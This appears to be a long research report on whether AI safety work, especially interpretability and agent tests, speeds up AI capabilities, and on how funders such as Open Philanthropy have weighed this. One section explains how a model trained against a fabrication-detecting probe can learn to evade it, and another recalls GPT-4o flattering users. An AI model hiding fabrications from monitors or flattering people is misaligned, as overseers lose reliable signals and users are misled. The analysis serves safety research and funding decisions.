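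A hypothetical calculation gives some idea of the size of the externality. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot AI's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company credited this to Kimi Delta Attention, another architectural change, a sparser design in which each token uses a smaller share of the network, and better training and data. If computing power grows fourfold each year, a 2.5-fold gain is worth about eight months of that growth. If the four changes contributed equally and short convolutions account for a tenth of the value of Kimi Delta Attention, short convolutions would have saved Moonshot AI about six days, only part of which can be credited to interpretability.

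The effect on when dangerous AI arrives may be smaller if Moonshot AI is behind the leaders, or larger if other developers copy the design, because models that handle long texts efficiently make better agents. The case study's first conclusion still looks sound, but its forecast about the architecture was too pessimistic.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. One example with a small effect shows that spillover from interpretability is possible, which few people denied, but not that the harm from publishing usually exceeds the benefit. One commenter argued that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much either way. So few capability advances last that each case is weak evidence, but the rare one that does last could matter a lot.

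Another commenter argued that interpretability does net harm because alignment is harder than capabilities and fewer people work on it, so any general insight will mostly benefit capabilities. Someone replied that a problem can be easy because it has many solutions, so one more adds little, while a hard problem may have no known solution, so a single workable approach is very valuable. Both arguments are plausible, and which applies depends on the finding. For example, the first reliable way to tell when a model is lying would be worth more than a fifth way to handle long texts.

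### The challenge to name one advance

In another online exchange in 2023, someone claimed that interpretability research had produced almost no capabilities externalities and asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone else replied that Hyena would qualify if it delivered what its developers promised.

H3 doesn't meet the challenge. Its inspiration is well documented, but the largest H3 model was far smaller than GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. The results for the two hybrids also suggest that the influence wasn't decisive. K3 is a substantial model near the state of the art, but interpretability influenced only one small part of it, and that part had another source.

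*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives other examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus invented a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the previous best result on ImageNet, a well-known test. This is the clearest answer to the challenge, because the same people invented the method and used it to improve a leading system. But the work is more than a decade old and concerns image recognition.

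For language models, Potts mentions positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Researchers studied how the early versions failed and replaced them with versions that helped make today's very long inputs possible, a substantial and lasting advance. Potts calls this research interpretability "in a broad sense" because it relied on ordinary analysis of what networks learn rather than on reverse-engineering their mechanisms. Under a definition this broad, refusing to fund interpretability would mean refusing to fund much of the science of neural networks.

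One example that critics of interpretability use does not require interpretability. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and Mckernon, 2023) cites DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. DeepMind used the result to train a model that outperformed its competitors. Researchers can find such a pattern by training models of different sizes and comparing their errors, without looking inside any of them.

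Nobody has publicly identified a leading language model that owes a decisive advance to reverse-engineering. That is fairly good evidence against a large externality so far, though companies rarely explain how they chose their designs. Still, what happened to short convolutions makes it too strong to claim that there is almost no externality. The record may change, because some researchers want it to. Potts, who considers interpretability critical for AI, urges the field to produce more concrete improvements in models and to rely less on safety as its purpose.

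Potts admits that interpretability has no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem with further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a mechanism inside the model. A funder who cites interpretability's few successes in capabilities as a reason to doubt that it improves them should, for the same reason, expect less from it in safety.

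### Training against internal signals

Interpretability could affect training more directly if developers use internal signals as rewards. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is inventing a fact. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already checked. As the model answers new questions, developers can then lower its reward whenever the probe detects an invented fact.

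A probe costs less than a human rater and can be used without a reference answer, so it could provide rewards in subjects such as law, which RLVR doesn't cover because no program can check the answers. Using probes as rewards is therefore one of the likelier ways for interpretability to cause a large capabilities externality.

Training a model to avoid a probe's flags could also destroy the probe's value for safety. The model can get a higher reward by inventing fewer answers or by inventing them in ways the probe doesn't recognise, and training reinforces either change. Suppose a probe flags 90 of every 100 invented answers before training. After training, the model gives another 1,000 answers and the probe flags only five. The model may have become honest, or it may still have invented 100 answers, 95 of them undetected. The developer can't tell from the probe which has happened. Someone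 has to check the answers by other means, which is hardest in the subjects where the probe was supposed to help.

A developer can reduce this problem by reserving a second probe for audits and never training against it. The second probe needs to rely on different signals, or training against the first may make both unreliable. The developer can also run the answer through an unchanged copy of the model and apply the probe to that copy. Training then can't change how the copy represents a given answer, though the model could still learn to write fabrications that the copy represents as true.

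Some other uses of internal signals keep the probe more reliable. A researcher might use a probe to find the questions on which a model invents facts, check those answers, and collect better training data on the same subjects. Training on that data doesn't directly reward the model for fooling the probe, though repeated rounds of selection could have a weaker version of that effect. Activation steering requires no training, because it adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Commenters on the case study considered this one of the few alignment methods that interpretability had produced, and one of them thought it also showed something about how models work.

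Funders should ask grantees how they plan to use a probe. An improved lie detector has a smaller capabilities externality if only auditors use it than if it serves as a training reward, and it also stays useful for longer.

### Riskier and safer sub-areas

The possible capabilities externality varies a lot within interpretability.

| Sub-area | Example | How it could speed up AI | Likely externality |
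|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of learning and architecture | Why transformers develop induction heads | Engineers copy a useful mechanism or make it form sooner | Largest |
| Auditing tools | A detector for invented facts | Developers fix one model's faults, or use the detector as a reward | Small for audits, larger for rewards |
| Toy models | How a tiny network does arithmetic | A mechanism or method turns out to apply widely | Usually very small |

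Theory carries the most risk because a finding about how networks learn may apply to every model of the same type, and so could improve many training runs. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer. They found that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. If the same were true of large models, developers might save computing power by starting training with short texts. This is only a possibility, because the analysis concerns a minimal task.

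An auditing tool usually reveals something about a particular model, such as a bias caused by gaps in its training data. The developer can repair that model, but competitors learn little about how to improve theirs.

Toy models seem the safest to study because they are so far from commercial systems, but a model's small size isn't enough to make research on it safe. Neel Nanda analyzed how a small network learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use when they add hours on a clock. Shovelain and Mckernon think this work is unlikely to improve capabilities directly, though they allow that better general methods could have unforeseen uses. However, Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads in toy models with only two layers, and H3's designers diagnosed its predecessors with sequences of no more than 30 tokens. A funder should consider whether the mechanism being studied would be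 useful in other networks. A method for modular arithmetic probably wouldn't be, but a way to look things up in earlier text is useful almost everywhere.

Shovelain and Mckernon advise people who worry about externalities to move to a safety topic with no use for capabilities, choose a safer sub-topic within interpretability, or continue cautiously and think about whom they tell. They think studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because a developer could feed knowledge of its plans back into the system to improve its planning. They also prefer explanations meant for people to explanations meant for AI, since a system that understands itself could more easily improve itself.

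The advice about values is sensible, and a commenter on the case study independently recommended it. The commenter thought Anthropic's broad attempt to understand transformers had mostly helped capabilities because most easy discoveries have nothing to do with alignment. A narrower project on how models represent values would produce fewer such discoveries. Another participant objected that narrow projects solve only known problems, while broad ones may reveal problems nobody thought to look for. If the most dangerous failures are still unknown, a funder who pays only for narrow work could miss them.

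The distinction between explanations meant for people and those meant for AI is harder to apply. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, and an AI system that does research can read any published explanation. A funder can avoid paying for tools designed to help a model modify itself, but can't ensure that only people will use the other interpretability tools it funds.

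Shovelain and Mckernon also consider what happens if cautious people leave interpretability research. Companies would still study their networks for commercial reasons, and might do so more recklessly. But Shovelain and Mckernon suspect that commercial researchers already outnumber the cautious ones by so much that the risk would change little if the cautious ones left, and those who left could do a lot of good in other safety research.

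Changes in architecture also make safety research harder. Sharkey and colleagues point out that most mechanistic interpretability research has covered just three families of networks, two of them transformers. Researchers have shown that some methods also work on state-space models, but nobody knows how far the findings carry over. If hybrids like K3 become standard, some of the auditing tools that safety funders have paid for may need rebuilding. Interpretability research would then have contributed a little to the change that made its own tools less useful. Work on auditing the new designs is unlikely to speed up AI development much unless it also reveals what they lack.

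## What funders have excluded, and how they decided

Agent building, RLHF and interpretability all have critics who oppose funding at least some of the work, but it is hard to find a funder that has publicly refused any of them because of a capabilities externality. Open Philanthropy came closest in 2023, when it funded tests of AI agents but excluded projects to build better ones, though it didn't give the risk of accelerating AI capabilities as its reason. Other funders have rules that would exclude some of the same projects, mostly for other reasons.

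### The 2023 calls for tests of agents

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals. One was for benchmarks of what AI agents can do, with expected grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, and the other was for wider research on the real-world effects of language models. Each benchmark project had to include results for at least one baseline agent, which the grantee might have to build. Open Philanthropy accepted that some projects would improve agent design as a result, and excluded only those whose main aim was a better design. Its examples of papers that would not have qualified included ReAct, a simple loop that many testers now use as their baseline, and Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on its failed attempts.

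Both requests for proposals (RFPs) excluded work on "more capable LLM agents or tools", according to *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar about them. The same slide rules out jailbreak tests and most experiments in toy settings, which a funder worried about accelerating capabilities would have little reason to avoid. A separate slide discusses capabilities externalities, but only those of the benchmarks. The presenter suggested keeping some benchmarks private, and personally thought the benefits of most benchmarks outweighed the acceleration.

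The exclusion may therefore have been an ordinary limit on scope, since a new agent design doesn't measure anything. It may also have been meant to avoid accelerating capabilities, which the people who wrote the calls were clearly thinking about. Both motives could have played a part, but only the first appears in the text. Leaving a topic out of two calls also doesn't show that a funder would refuse to fund it elsewhere.

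The benchmarks may have had a larger capabilities externality than the excluded designs would have. Open Philanthropy preferred tests whose scores would rise gradually, for instance by giving partial credit for unfinished tasks, so that observers would get early warning of dangerous abilities. Partial credit also helps a developer training an agent, because it shows which changes are working long before the agent can finish the task.

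In early 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that evaluators, the intended users, had already used several of the funded benchmarks to test leading models before release. It then opened a follow-up call for research on how much scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning improve a model's performance, and on how the returns to investing in each vary with the model's size and design. Evaluators need this information, but a company could use the same results to decide which improvement to pay for.

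### Cotra's survey and the unilateralist's curse

Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 programme at Open Philanthropy, expected the tests to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought they would still do more good than harm, because they could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and make it possible to require precautions once AI reached certain levels of ability. Before going ahead, she wanted to make sure she wasn't falling prey to the unilateralist's curse.

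The unilateralist's curse can arise when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each judges the action separately, and the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one funds the project is 65 per cent. If they agreed to fund it only when at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. But this rule helps much less if the funders all rely on the same mistaken argument.

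Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years, and asked for replies by 8 September 2023. She tried to include academics, company researchers, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. Thirty (64 per cent) replied. Those who let her name them include Christiano, Soares, Habryka and Bostrom.

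The main question was whether the call would be positive or negative overall, ignoring what else Open Philanthropy could do with its resources. Each answer included a description of the respondent's confidence.

| Answer | Wording of the confidence level | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "about as confident as I ever get on debated questions of AI strategy" | 11 |
| Lean positive | "not as confident about this as I am about other AI strategy debates" | 14 |
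| No idea | A probability very close to 50%, or one that "fluctuates wildly averaging to 50%" | 4 |
| Lean negative | "not as confident about this as I am about some other AI strategy debates" | 1 |
| Negative | "about as confident as I ever get on debated questions of AI strategy" | 0 |

Of the 30 respondents, 25 were on the favourable side. Cotra also noted that 29 (97 per cent) would not vote to stop the calls, but that figure includes the four who had no idea. These totals overstate how comfortable the respondents were. When she asked for their instinct before careful thought, 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn.

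The one person who leaned negative did not publish any reasons. Soares, who answered "No idea", gave the most sceptical public reply. He hoped the tests would help more than he expected. He feared that they would miss the real dangers and create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding if they revealed dangerous abilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits for the current kind of AI and on alternatives to it. He therefore objected mainly that the tests might bring little benefit, rather than that they would greatly accelerate AI progress.

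Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the grants paid for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading language model on a wide variety of games, but probably good to fund fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million. No other published reply comes as close to distinguishing between testing agents and building them. He was less sure about generic interpretability research but guessed that it was also worth funding.

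Even some supporters had reservations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, was as confident in the plan as he ever was about AI strategy, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, would have been even more confident in tests aimed specifically at dangerous abilities, because they would do less to advance AI in general.

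Even if all 17 people who didn't reply to Cotra had been opposed, supporters would still have been a majority of those she asked, at 25 of 47. A more serious problem is that she chose the people herself, and all of them already worked on AI risk. She invited respondents to suggest missing people or schools of thought, but nobody did.

The survey wasn't anonymous, and Cotra began the email by saying that she wanted to launch the call. One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra was a senior official at a funder with great influence over the field. Some respondents may have hesitated to tell a possible future funder that her plan was harmful. Cotra was also married to Christiano, one of the respondents. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals, part of the organisation he ran, from applying.

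Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5 (a well-developed view of their own). But people in a small field read the same arguments. Habryka, who gave himself a 5, said he had learned much of his thinking on these matters from people around MIRI. The respondents' opinions therefore protect against the unilateralist's curse less well than 30 fully independent ones would.

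The survey supports the decision to pay for tests more than the decision to exclude agent building. Cotra asked about a draft that combined the two calls for proposals, and she did not ask whether to fund better agents. The survey is still an unusually open attempt by a funder to check for a capabilities externality before spending money.

A survey like this is also useful when a funder is inclined to refuse a grant. A refusal normally matters less than a grant, because another funder can still support the work. But where a single funder pays for most of the work on a topic, its refusal is nearly a veto, and other funders can't easily correct it if it is too cautious.

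### The 2025 call for technical safety research

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety, and listed 21 areas. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites, put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked.

In its descriptions of 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) never gave a capabilities externality as a reason to avoid an area or to rate it low. It gave other reasons for the three areas marked with daggers. It thought that two of them, designing more transparent kinds of language model and clarifying concepts about AI risk, had attracted researchers "out of proportion to [their] tractability". The third, new "moonshot" plans for aligning superintelligence, had in its view failed to make clear progress. It added that it might lack the expertise to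 recognise a useful proposal in any of the three.

Several of the projects that Open Philanthropy invited could in fact advance capabilities.

| Area | Marking | An example of what it invited | Possible capabilities externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Find and remove "noise" in a model's weights | The model performs better |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Combine small, narrow AIs into a more general system | A better agent design |
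| Toy models for interpretability | None | Work out how a model learns from text in its prompt | Engineers copy the mechanism into new designs |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Explain why neural networks generalise so well | Developers train models more efficiently |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Change the standard design at little cost to ability | Probably small, unless the new design turns out to be better |

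Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use white-box techniques, which use a model's internals, to get the highest possible performance out of a model during tests. It acknowledged that strong versions of these techniques could also be used to improve a model after training, and considered this an advantage.

The second row is more surprising, given that Open Philanthropy excluded agent designs in 2023. The proposal would aim to make AI's reasoning easier to read by having small AIs pass messages to one another in ordinary language, much like the agents that Christiano considered unusually safe. But a group that succeeded would have built a new kind of agent. Either Open Philanthropy had become less worried about agent designs by 2025, or it had excluded them in 2023 mainly because they were off topic.

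Interpretability makes up most of the seven areas on model transparency in Open Philanthropy's call, including one favourite. Open Philanthropy gave no warning about theories of how networks learn, where the capabilities externality could be largest. For moonshots, it preferred methods with some chance of using computing power as efficiently as current language models. It wanted a low alignment tax, but a method that was much more efficient than current models would be valuable to any developer.

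Two of Open Philanthropy's rules would have steered money away from some work that also advances capabilities. Researchers looking for misbehaviour had to study cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, not cases where it misunderstands a request or makes something up. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to disappear as companies made their models more capable. Proposals rejected under this rule would often have made models generally better at their work. For externalized reasoning, it wanted projects that went further than companies already had a commercial reason to go. Both rules are about neglectedness, but they would exclude some of the projects that someone concerned about capabilities externalities would refuse to fund.

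Open Philanthropy said it favoured areas its evaluators knew well and expected to fund some work outside those areas, so the list also isn't a ranking of all safety research. A topic may be missing only because the evaluators didn't know much about it.

This call appears to have no public successor in 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says that trainees with the funder's team may help write a section of a future call, so the funder probably intends to open another.

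### Rules at other funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published the rule that people most often read as a ban on capabilities externalities. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures, NSF declined proposals that would make systems safer mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety. NSF gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

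*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement for people in AI safety, describes the NSF's rule as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter objected that the rule is much narrower. It excludes projects that make a system safer only by making it more competent, but would allow a tool for understanding models that turned out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

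The commenter's reading is closer to the text. In the photo sorter example, the rule would exclude the team that improved its warnings by pretraining on more photographs, because the whole gain came from better accuracy. It would not exclude a new way of detecting strange photographs that also sped up training. The NSF even said that safety might require methods that improve performance by directly adapting a system's internal logic. Unlike restraint, which concerns what else the research might do, the rule concerns where a safety gain comes from. The NSF has since archived the programme, whose last deadline was in January 2024.

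The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, explicitly cites spillover as a reason not to fund some research. It supports work that helps AI systems cooperate with people and with one another, but recognises that the same skills can do harm. Understanding what others want helps an agent negotiate with them, but also helps it deceive and manipulate them. Similarly, an agent that can credibly commit to an agreement can also credibly commit to a threat. The foundation therefore looks for "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperative abilities much more than abilities that also serve harmful ends.

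This is the clearest published criterion of its kind, but it calls for a good balance and doesn't ban anything. The foundation gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring AI's coercive abilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation. The criterion mainly concerns how AI systems could use particular skills to harm others, while most advocates of restraint are more concerned with how soon powerful AI arrives.

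The Cooperative AI Foundation separately assesses neglectedness, meaning whether someone would do the work anyway. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation told applicants that it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can usually attract other money. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) follows similar reasoning. The call offers up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents, and focuses on problems that market forces will leave unsolved.

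A proposal to build a better commercial agent would probably fail the neglectedness test and might also fail the differential progress test. An outsider who saw only the rejection could not tell which test the funder had based it on.

UK AISI has defined the scope of its Alignment Project by what the research should achieve. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says projects should either prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them, or produce systems that don't attempt them. A possible capabilities externality evidently doesn't disqualify a project, since the fund is paying for the Stanford study of an optimiser that may also speed up training. Reviewers may have considered the speed-up and judged the safety benefit to be larger. Applications have closed, and UK AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in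 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Why little funding doesn't prove restraint

Funders usually announce the projects they support but rarely disclose the ones they reject. UK AISI's list of the 60 projects from its first round doesn't include reasons for rejecting the more than 700 other applications. Rejected applicants may not know the reasons either. The Cooperative AI Foundation warned that it did not expect to have time to give feedback to applicants it rejected at the first stage. No funder appears to have published a count of the proposals it refused because of capabilities externalities.

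Without such information, a low number of grants is weak evidence of motive. Suppose a fund like AISI's received six applications for better agent scaffolding and rejected them all. If it approved 7.5 per cent of all applications, roughly AISI's rate, and had no objection to scaffolding, the chance of all six failing would still be 63 per cent. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only if there were about 40 such applications. Even if all 40 were rejected, the applications might have been weak, or the reviewers might have expected companies to do the work.

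Private refusals may be more common than the published rules suggest. A grantmaker who rejects a project out of worry that it would help developers may not say so, because the explanation could draw attention to a useful idea. Telling an applicant that a project doesn't fit is also easier than saying it might be dangerous. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence that restraint is rare, and it can't be used to estimate how much research these refusals have prevented.

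A written exclusion that gives a reason is much better evidence, as is an explanation from the person who made the decision. Funders could also publish how many proposals they rejected for each main reason, without naming the applicants. Those counts would still miss researchers who saw that a call excluded their work and didn't apply.

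## What is lost by too much caution

A funder who turns down a project out of caution may lose useful research while barely delaying progress in AI capabilities. Nobody appears to have measured how much alignment research has gone undone for this reason. The evidence comes mostly from essays, the debates in their comments, and one survey.

### Three kinds of withdrawal

The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that many people who worry about AI had begun to treat slowing it down as a goal in itself. The essay objects to three kinds of individual withdrawal, in which worried people hold back while everyone else carries on, but it doesn't object to every way of slowing AI down.

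- Capabilities withdrawal: people refuse jobs that involve making AI more capable.
- Alignment withdrawal: researchers avoid certain alignment topics or keep their results to themselves.
- General withdrawal: people stay away from anything that might help the AI industry, such as investing in start-ups or building apps on language models.

As long as most AI researchers don't share the worry, people who withdraw can only delay AI. The essay calls the delay minor but doesn't estimate it, and leaves readers to judge whether the time gained is worth what is lost. This is a large gap, because the whole argument depends on the delay being small.

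The essay's most serious warning is that if everyone who fears AI left the leading companies, less careful people would build the first general AI. Refusing a grant for interpretability doesn't have that effect, so not all of the costs in the essay apply to funders.

### Research, experience and contacts

The most direct loss is the research itself. The essay argues that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general AI without learning how to build a general AI, so promising alignment research will usually have some use for capabilities. A rule against such research would then exclude some of the best projects. The loss is small if others would soon do the same work, as Christiano believes of RLHF, and larger for methods that customers don't ask for.

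Restraint can also leave researchers without engineering experience. They eventually have to make their methods work in a company's training run, on a very large model and to a deadline. Those who have avoided all useful engineering will have to learn it when mistakes matter most, which is one reason Christiano gave for working on RLHF. The essay adds that alignment researchers would have less computing power, practical knowledge and access to the newest models if the companies that now employ them no longer cared about AI risk.

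One commenter, an engineer, listed three tasks: solving alignment, getting every leading company to adopt the solution, and ensuring that nobody later builds an equally powerful unaligned system. The engineer doubted that a small group in Berkeley or London that took care to talk to nobody could solve alignment, and was certain it couldn't do the other two. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also commented on the essay, was sceptical that alignment research depends on working with the newest models. If he is right, inexperience with those models does less harm to the research, though it still makes the results harder to put into practice.

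The essay also warns that cautious researchers lose contact and credibility with the people who build AI. Engineers who never meet alignment researchers are unlikely to read their papers. Governments listen to famous AI researchers, and the organisers of a 2023 public statement on AI risk listed such people first among the signatories. A commenter replied that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two well-known academics who warn about AI, are credible partly because they don't work for a leading company. The author answered that both became respected by publishing AI research. If worried students avoid such research, fewer future professors will share their concern. The commenter accepted that this could matter but expected it to take decades.

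Another commenter pointed out that expert opinion isn't fixed. If many talented people refuse to work on capabilities, that is itself a change in expert opinion. Someone else supported the essay by mentioning that MIRI, an early leader in AI safety, lost influence after it stopped publishing much. But many other groups entered the field in those years, so MIRI might have lost influence anyway.

A strict rule can also select for work that is too remote from real AI systems to matter. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals. Forty are about current systems, and 10 of these would eventually reduce risk. The other 60 have little to do with any real system, and only three of them would reduce risk. That makes 13 useful projects. A rule against any visible spillover into capabilities excludes 30 of the practical proposals but only six of the remote ones. If the rule excludes useful and useless proposals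 at the same rate within each group, about five useful projects remain among 64. A fund that picks 20 at random can then expect 1.6 useful projects, compared with 2.6 without the rule.

These numbers are invented, and some people would reverse them. One commenter thought the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models, so researchers could set experiments aside for a while and lose little. On that view, the rule improves the portfolio.

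Restraint may also leave an overhang of unrealized capability gains that others later achieve in a faster burst. That would erase part of the delay the funder gave up the research to get.

### Deciding case by case

In a comment, the essay's author offered three psychological explanations for why people accept these losses. People fear making AI riskier more than they value making it safer. They feel more responsible for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow by doing nothing. Fear also makes them quicker to believe in uncertain harms than in uncertain benefits. For example, they will believe that one published capabilities paper makes AI riskier, but not that capabilities researchers who worry about AI risk reduce it by making the concern more credible to others.

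These biases may well exist, but researchers whose careers depend on a project are tempted in the other direction, to believe that it does no harm. Neither side's motives can show which side is right about the facts. Byrnes suggested another motive for caution, the principle "first, do no harm", which some people hold as a moral rule rather than an estimate of risk.

The author thought most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding AI up and asked only how to reduce its risks. Byrnes called it "a really bad plan" to ignore the speed-up. He agreed that caution has most of the downsides described in the essay, but wanted people to weigh them in each case. Some projects barely speed AI up and do a lot for safety, while others do the reverse, and someone who has decided not to think about the speed-up can't tell them apart. Byrnes weighs his own work this way, publishing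 some ideas and withholding others. He finds it stressful and says he will never know whether he decided correctly.

Byrnes also thought the essay had missed the option of waiting. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, others must discover before anyone can build general AI. The researcher can keep it private until someone else publishes it, and only then discuss the alignment work that depends on it. Byrnes considers this a clear win.

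Waiting for others to publish an idea is less attractive to a funder than it sounds. If they will publish it soon, funding it now does little harm, so waiting gains little. If they will take years, waiting postpones the harm for longer, but it also delays the alignment research that depends on the idea by years. Companies may also discover the idea and keep it secret, and then outside researchers could wait indefinitely. Waiting works best when the follow-up research is short and can start late.

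Another commenter suggested that early-career researchers should worry less than established ones about advancing AI by accident. Beginners rarely do so and may otherwise be too afraid to do anything, while experienced people are more likely to find something useful.

### AE Studio's survey

The essay described a field that was becoming paralysed. A survey the following year suggests that most alignment researchers rejected the strictest version of the rule. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three worked for AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment programme.

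AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through a LessWrong post, *Survey for alignment researchers*. The company promised that the form would be anonymous and take 10 to 15 minutes, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who completed it. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then guessed how the alignment community as a whole would answer. A later AE Studio essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), gives the figures for two of the statements.

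| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | About 70% |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | About 65% |

That essay describes the respondents as more than 100 grant-funded researchers, but AE Studio's other figures suggest the number was close to 100. AE Studio said about 80 per cent of the sample received some kind of funding for their work, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* lists donations on behalf of 93 people who met the condition of having a current grant.

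The respondents expected the community to be much more hostile to capabilities work than it was, which partly supports the 2023 essay. A researcher who wrongly expects disapproval may drop a project that most colleagues would have welcomed, so a taboo can do harm even if few people believe in it.

The result is weaker evidence that the majority is right. The survey asked people who do alignment research whether some alignment research should stop. Anyone who thinks most of it is harmful may have left the field or never joined. The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and tests of AI systems, both of which may advance capabilities, so many of them had a stake in the answer. Recruiting on LessWrong may have biased the sample the other way, because many advocates of restraint write there. About 88 of the 125 respondents disagreed with the first statement. If a little over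 50 more researchers had responded and not disagreed, those 88 would no longer be a majority.

One reader who stopped halfway through the survey suspected that it had attracted mainly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 75 per cent of respondents had done alignment work for more than a year. According to Berg and colleagues, 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

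The wording is a bigger problem because it leaves both the probability and the size of the advance unspecified. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, so even a strong advocate of restraint could disagree with the statement. Soares, for instance, asked researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities, while still supporting interpretability research. It would be more useful to specify an amount and ask, for example, whether to fund a promising safety method that brings dangerous AI a week closer.

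More than 60 per cent of the respondents also supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Berg and colleagues think the respondents believed AI was advancing so fast that alignment research could hardly speed it up. The respondents may also have reasoned, as the 2023 essay does, that a pause would restrain everyone, while giving up a project restrains only the researcher who does so.

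### The exchange under Altman's interview

The comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* in January 2023 included one of the few attempts to estimate the delay. Altman had said that AI capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other.

A commenter who had done early work on human feedback agreed that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading a crisis. But the commenter argued that if the main danger is AI that tries to cause harm, the goal should be to make AI safer at each level of ability, and reaching a level sooner doesn't do that. The commenter still opposed a policy of avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities, saying it would sacrifice "realistic approaches for safety in return for small delays in adoption" and that the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

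The human-feedback researcher guessed that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. If dangerous AI is five years away, 1 per cent is about 18 days. A strict rule that prevented all of that speed-up but also removed a quarter of the field's useful research would gain those 18 days and lose the equivalent of 15 months of the field's output.

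The researcher called this a rough argument and advised people to check the facts in each case. An average is also little help in judging the rare project that speeds up AI much more than the others.

A second commenter replied that safety researchers have plenty to work on that doesn't improve general capabilities, including most research on resisting adversarial attacks, detecting anomalies, finding trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) and making models honest. This commenter agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but thought people shouldn't try to calculate it for each decision, because researchers are uncertain, compete with one another, and easily persuade themselves that their own project is worth it. The commenter argued that a simple rule to keep spillover as low as possible would protect them from these errors,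 especially once the field has many members. The commenter cited InstructGPT, which in this account made ChatGPT arrive much sooner and drew billions of dollars into AI.

The human-feedback researcher preferred to judge research by its safety progress minus *X* times its acceleration of capabilities, where *X* is the harm from a unit of capabilities relative to the benefit from a unit of safety. If *X* is below nine, ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities is better than one unit of safety alone for the same labour. The researcher hadn't seen a reasonable estimate that supported the emphasis on spillover. Before ChatGPT, Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without attracting attention, so the researcher thought critics should object to companies that create hype, not to research that makes products work.

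The two also meant different things by spillover. The human-feedback researcher included anything that makes AI more commercially valuable. Many products stay off the market because models are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so successful research on robustness or honesty would count. The advocate of minimal spillover counted only general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and accurate image recognition. Training a classifier to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so such training has no spillover by this definition. If it became the best way to raise accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

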